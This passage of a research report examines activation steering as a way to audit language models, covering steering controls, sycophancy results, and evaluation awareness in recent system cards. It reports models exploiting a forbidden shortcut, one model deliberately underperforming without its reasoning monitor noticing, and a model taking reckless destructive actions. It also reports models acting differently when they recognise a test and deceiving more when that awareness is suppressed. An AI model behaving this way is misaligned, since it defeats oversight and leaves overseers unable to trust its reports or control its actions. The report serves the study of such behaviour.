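Because random vectors are a weak control, *SteerCheck* also compares a vector with more demanding alternatives. Like Sadeghi and Becker, its researchers first give all vectors the same dose, here the Kullback–Leibler divergence that steering causes on neutral prompts. For a small steering strength $c$, it is approximately

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^T F v$$

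where the matrix $F$ describes how strongly the predictions respond to changes in each direction. The researchers set $c$ separately for each vector so that $\kappa$ was about 0.1.

They tested a difference of means against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. It raised the logit of the truthful answer relative to the sycophantic one by 4.23 on average. They compared it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds:

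| Comparison vectors | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Beat the named vector | Cosine with it of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random directions among the eight main components of the activations | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Same contrast pairs, each with a random sign | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

By the strict criterion the researchers fixed in advance, the vector's average effect was clearly larger than that of the first two kinds but not the third. The third kind is harder to beat partly because many of its vectors resemble the original. In the earlier formality example, the differences (1, 0) and (3, −2) average to (2, −1). Reversing the sign of the first gives (1, −1), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the original vector. Reversing the second instead gives (−1, 1), which has a cosine of −0.95. Every combination of signs here lies close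 to the original line, even though random signs are supposed to remove the meaning of the pairs.

The same happened in Qwen, where all four vectors that beat the original had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it. The vector is therefore not arbitrary, but nearby directions work almost as well. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 had 73 per cent of its effect, and random ones averaged 26 per cent. An auditor could conclude that the effect depends on the vector's general direction, but not that this exact vector represents truthfulness.

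Anthropic's control used ten random features. With ten comparison vectors, the lowest possible p-value in the kind of test that *SteerCheck* uses is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, even if none of the vectors has any effect. Anthropic also matched the features' lengths but not their dose. Its control makes a general disturbance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the effect is specific to recognising tests.

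A vector against sycophancy should help the model when a user is wrong without making it contradict a user who is right. *SteerCheck* tested both situations with 64 facts, two models and two ways of scoring answers. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering made the model favour the correct answer more when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also made the model favour the correct answer less when the user was right. The vector seems to have made the model disagree with the user regardless of the facts.

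The results changed again when three people rated the models' free-form answers to the same facts. Steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, with no loss for users who were right. The gain was under 2 points in Qwen, the only model that had passed on one of the automatic scores. The main comparison of directions covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model, so its percentages may not hold for Claude.

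### Newer system cards

Anthropic extended its steering tests on Opus 4.6 to deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. Apart from the increase in cooperation with misuse, the effects were limited. In one of its Mythos models, however, suppressing the representations of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than it did in other recent models, so the effect on one model evidently does not reliably predict the effect on the next.

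The problem that prompted these tests remains. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could apparently distinguish most tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it scored better than any previous model on the company's automated behavioural audit, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. However, a model's recognition that it is being tested could distort the results of a behavioural audit. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's figures for how often this may happen. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed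 each audit transcript, and a judge model scored whether internal awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. The judge found such a connection in 36 per cent of transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for the later Mythos 5.2.

These figures come from reading activations, not changing them, so they cannot show what the model would have done if it had been unaware of the test. They give almost no information about the direction or size of the effect of this awareness, a complaint cheema makes about the Mythos 5.2 card. Awareness is harmless if the model would have refused anyway. Rerunning the same transcripts with steering would give at least a rough estimate of the effect.

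OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes very hard hacking tasks with a forbidden shortcut built in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

OpenAI also monitors the reasoning the model writes before answering, but Astra controls this text better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to do badly on a test, Astra could do so without the monitor detecting it. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that don't rely on this written reasoning alone. Steering tests like Anthropic's are one candidate, since they don't require the model to write down what it has recognised.

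### Testing what causes misbehaviour

A representation found in a misbehaving model may not contribute to the misbehaviour. For example, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its activations indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. This awareness might restrain the model in other cases or have no influence.

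Steering can distinguish between these possibilities. If the awareness restrains the model, strengthening it should make destructive actions rarer and suppressing it should make them more common. If it has no influence, neither change should matter, provided that a random vector of the same dose also has no effect. According to *Section 4b*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used this approach on that model, steering vectors for emotions and personas to test what drives destructive actions.

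Finding a cause by steering takes more than one intervention. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the steering conditions with fewer remarks about being tested tended to show more concerning behaviour. Anthropic suggests that internal recognition of the test might both produce the remarks and prevent misbehaviour, or that writing the remarks might itself prevent misbehaviour. Researchers could test this by stopping the model from writing the remarks while leaving the internal representation alone. If behaviour stayed good, the first explanation would be more likely.

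Researchers also have to show that a model uses the direction when nobody steers it. The feature for fake or suspicious content offers some evidence, because it became more active on honeypots during training and subtracting it increased misbehaviour. Anthropic infers that the feature's growth probably contributed to the model's improvement on such tests. Other features also changed during the same training, including some for harmful personas that became less active, so it is unclear how much this one contributed.

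### What a safeguard would have to show

An audit is useful even if steering reveals a weakness in only a few cases, but a safeguard that steers a deployed model has to work for nearly every user. Its developer would first need to know how often it fails. If a test finds no failures in 100 independent cases, the true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent. With 50 cases, it could be about 6 per cent. Either rate would mean many failures for a model with millions of users. The number of failures counted also depends on who scores the answers. In *SteerCheck*, the automatic judge agreed too poorly with human raters to pass the researchers' own check.

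The safeguard would also have to work on inputs unlike those used to build and tune it. When *SteerCheck* repeated its procedure on 1,024 new test questions, steering did not reliably increase the share of correct answers in any of the three models tested. In Gemma-3-27B, the vector moved the average score in the wrong direction. Attackers will look for inputs that defeat the safeguard, so ordinary test questions are likely to understate the failure rate.

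Finally, the developer would have to show that the vector still works after further training. An autoencoder Anthropic trained on one version of Sonnet 4.5 fit other versions about equally well, yet subtracting the same vectors caused clearly more misbehaviour in an early version than in the final one. So a direction can keep its apparent meaning while its effect on behaviour changes. The developer would need to remeasure the failure rate after every update to the model, and keep another safeguard in place until then.
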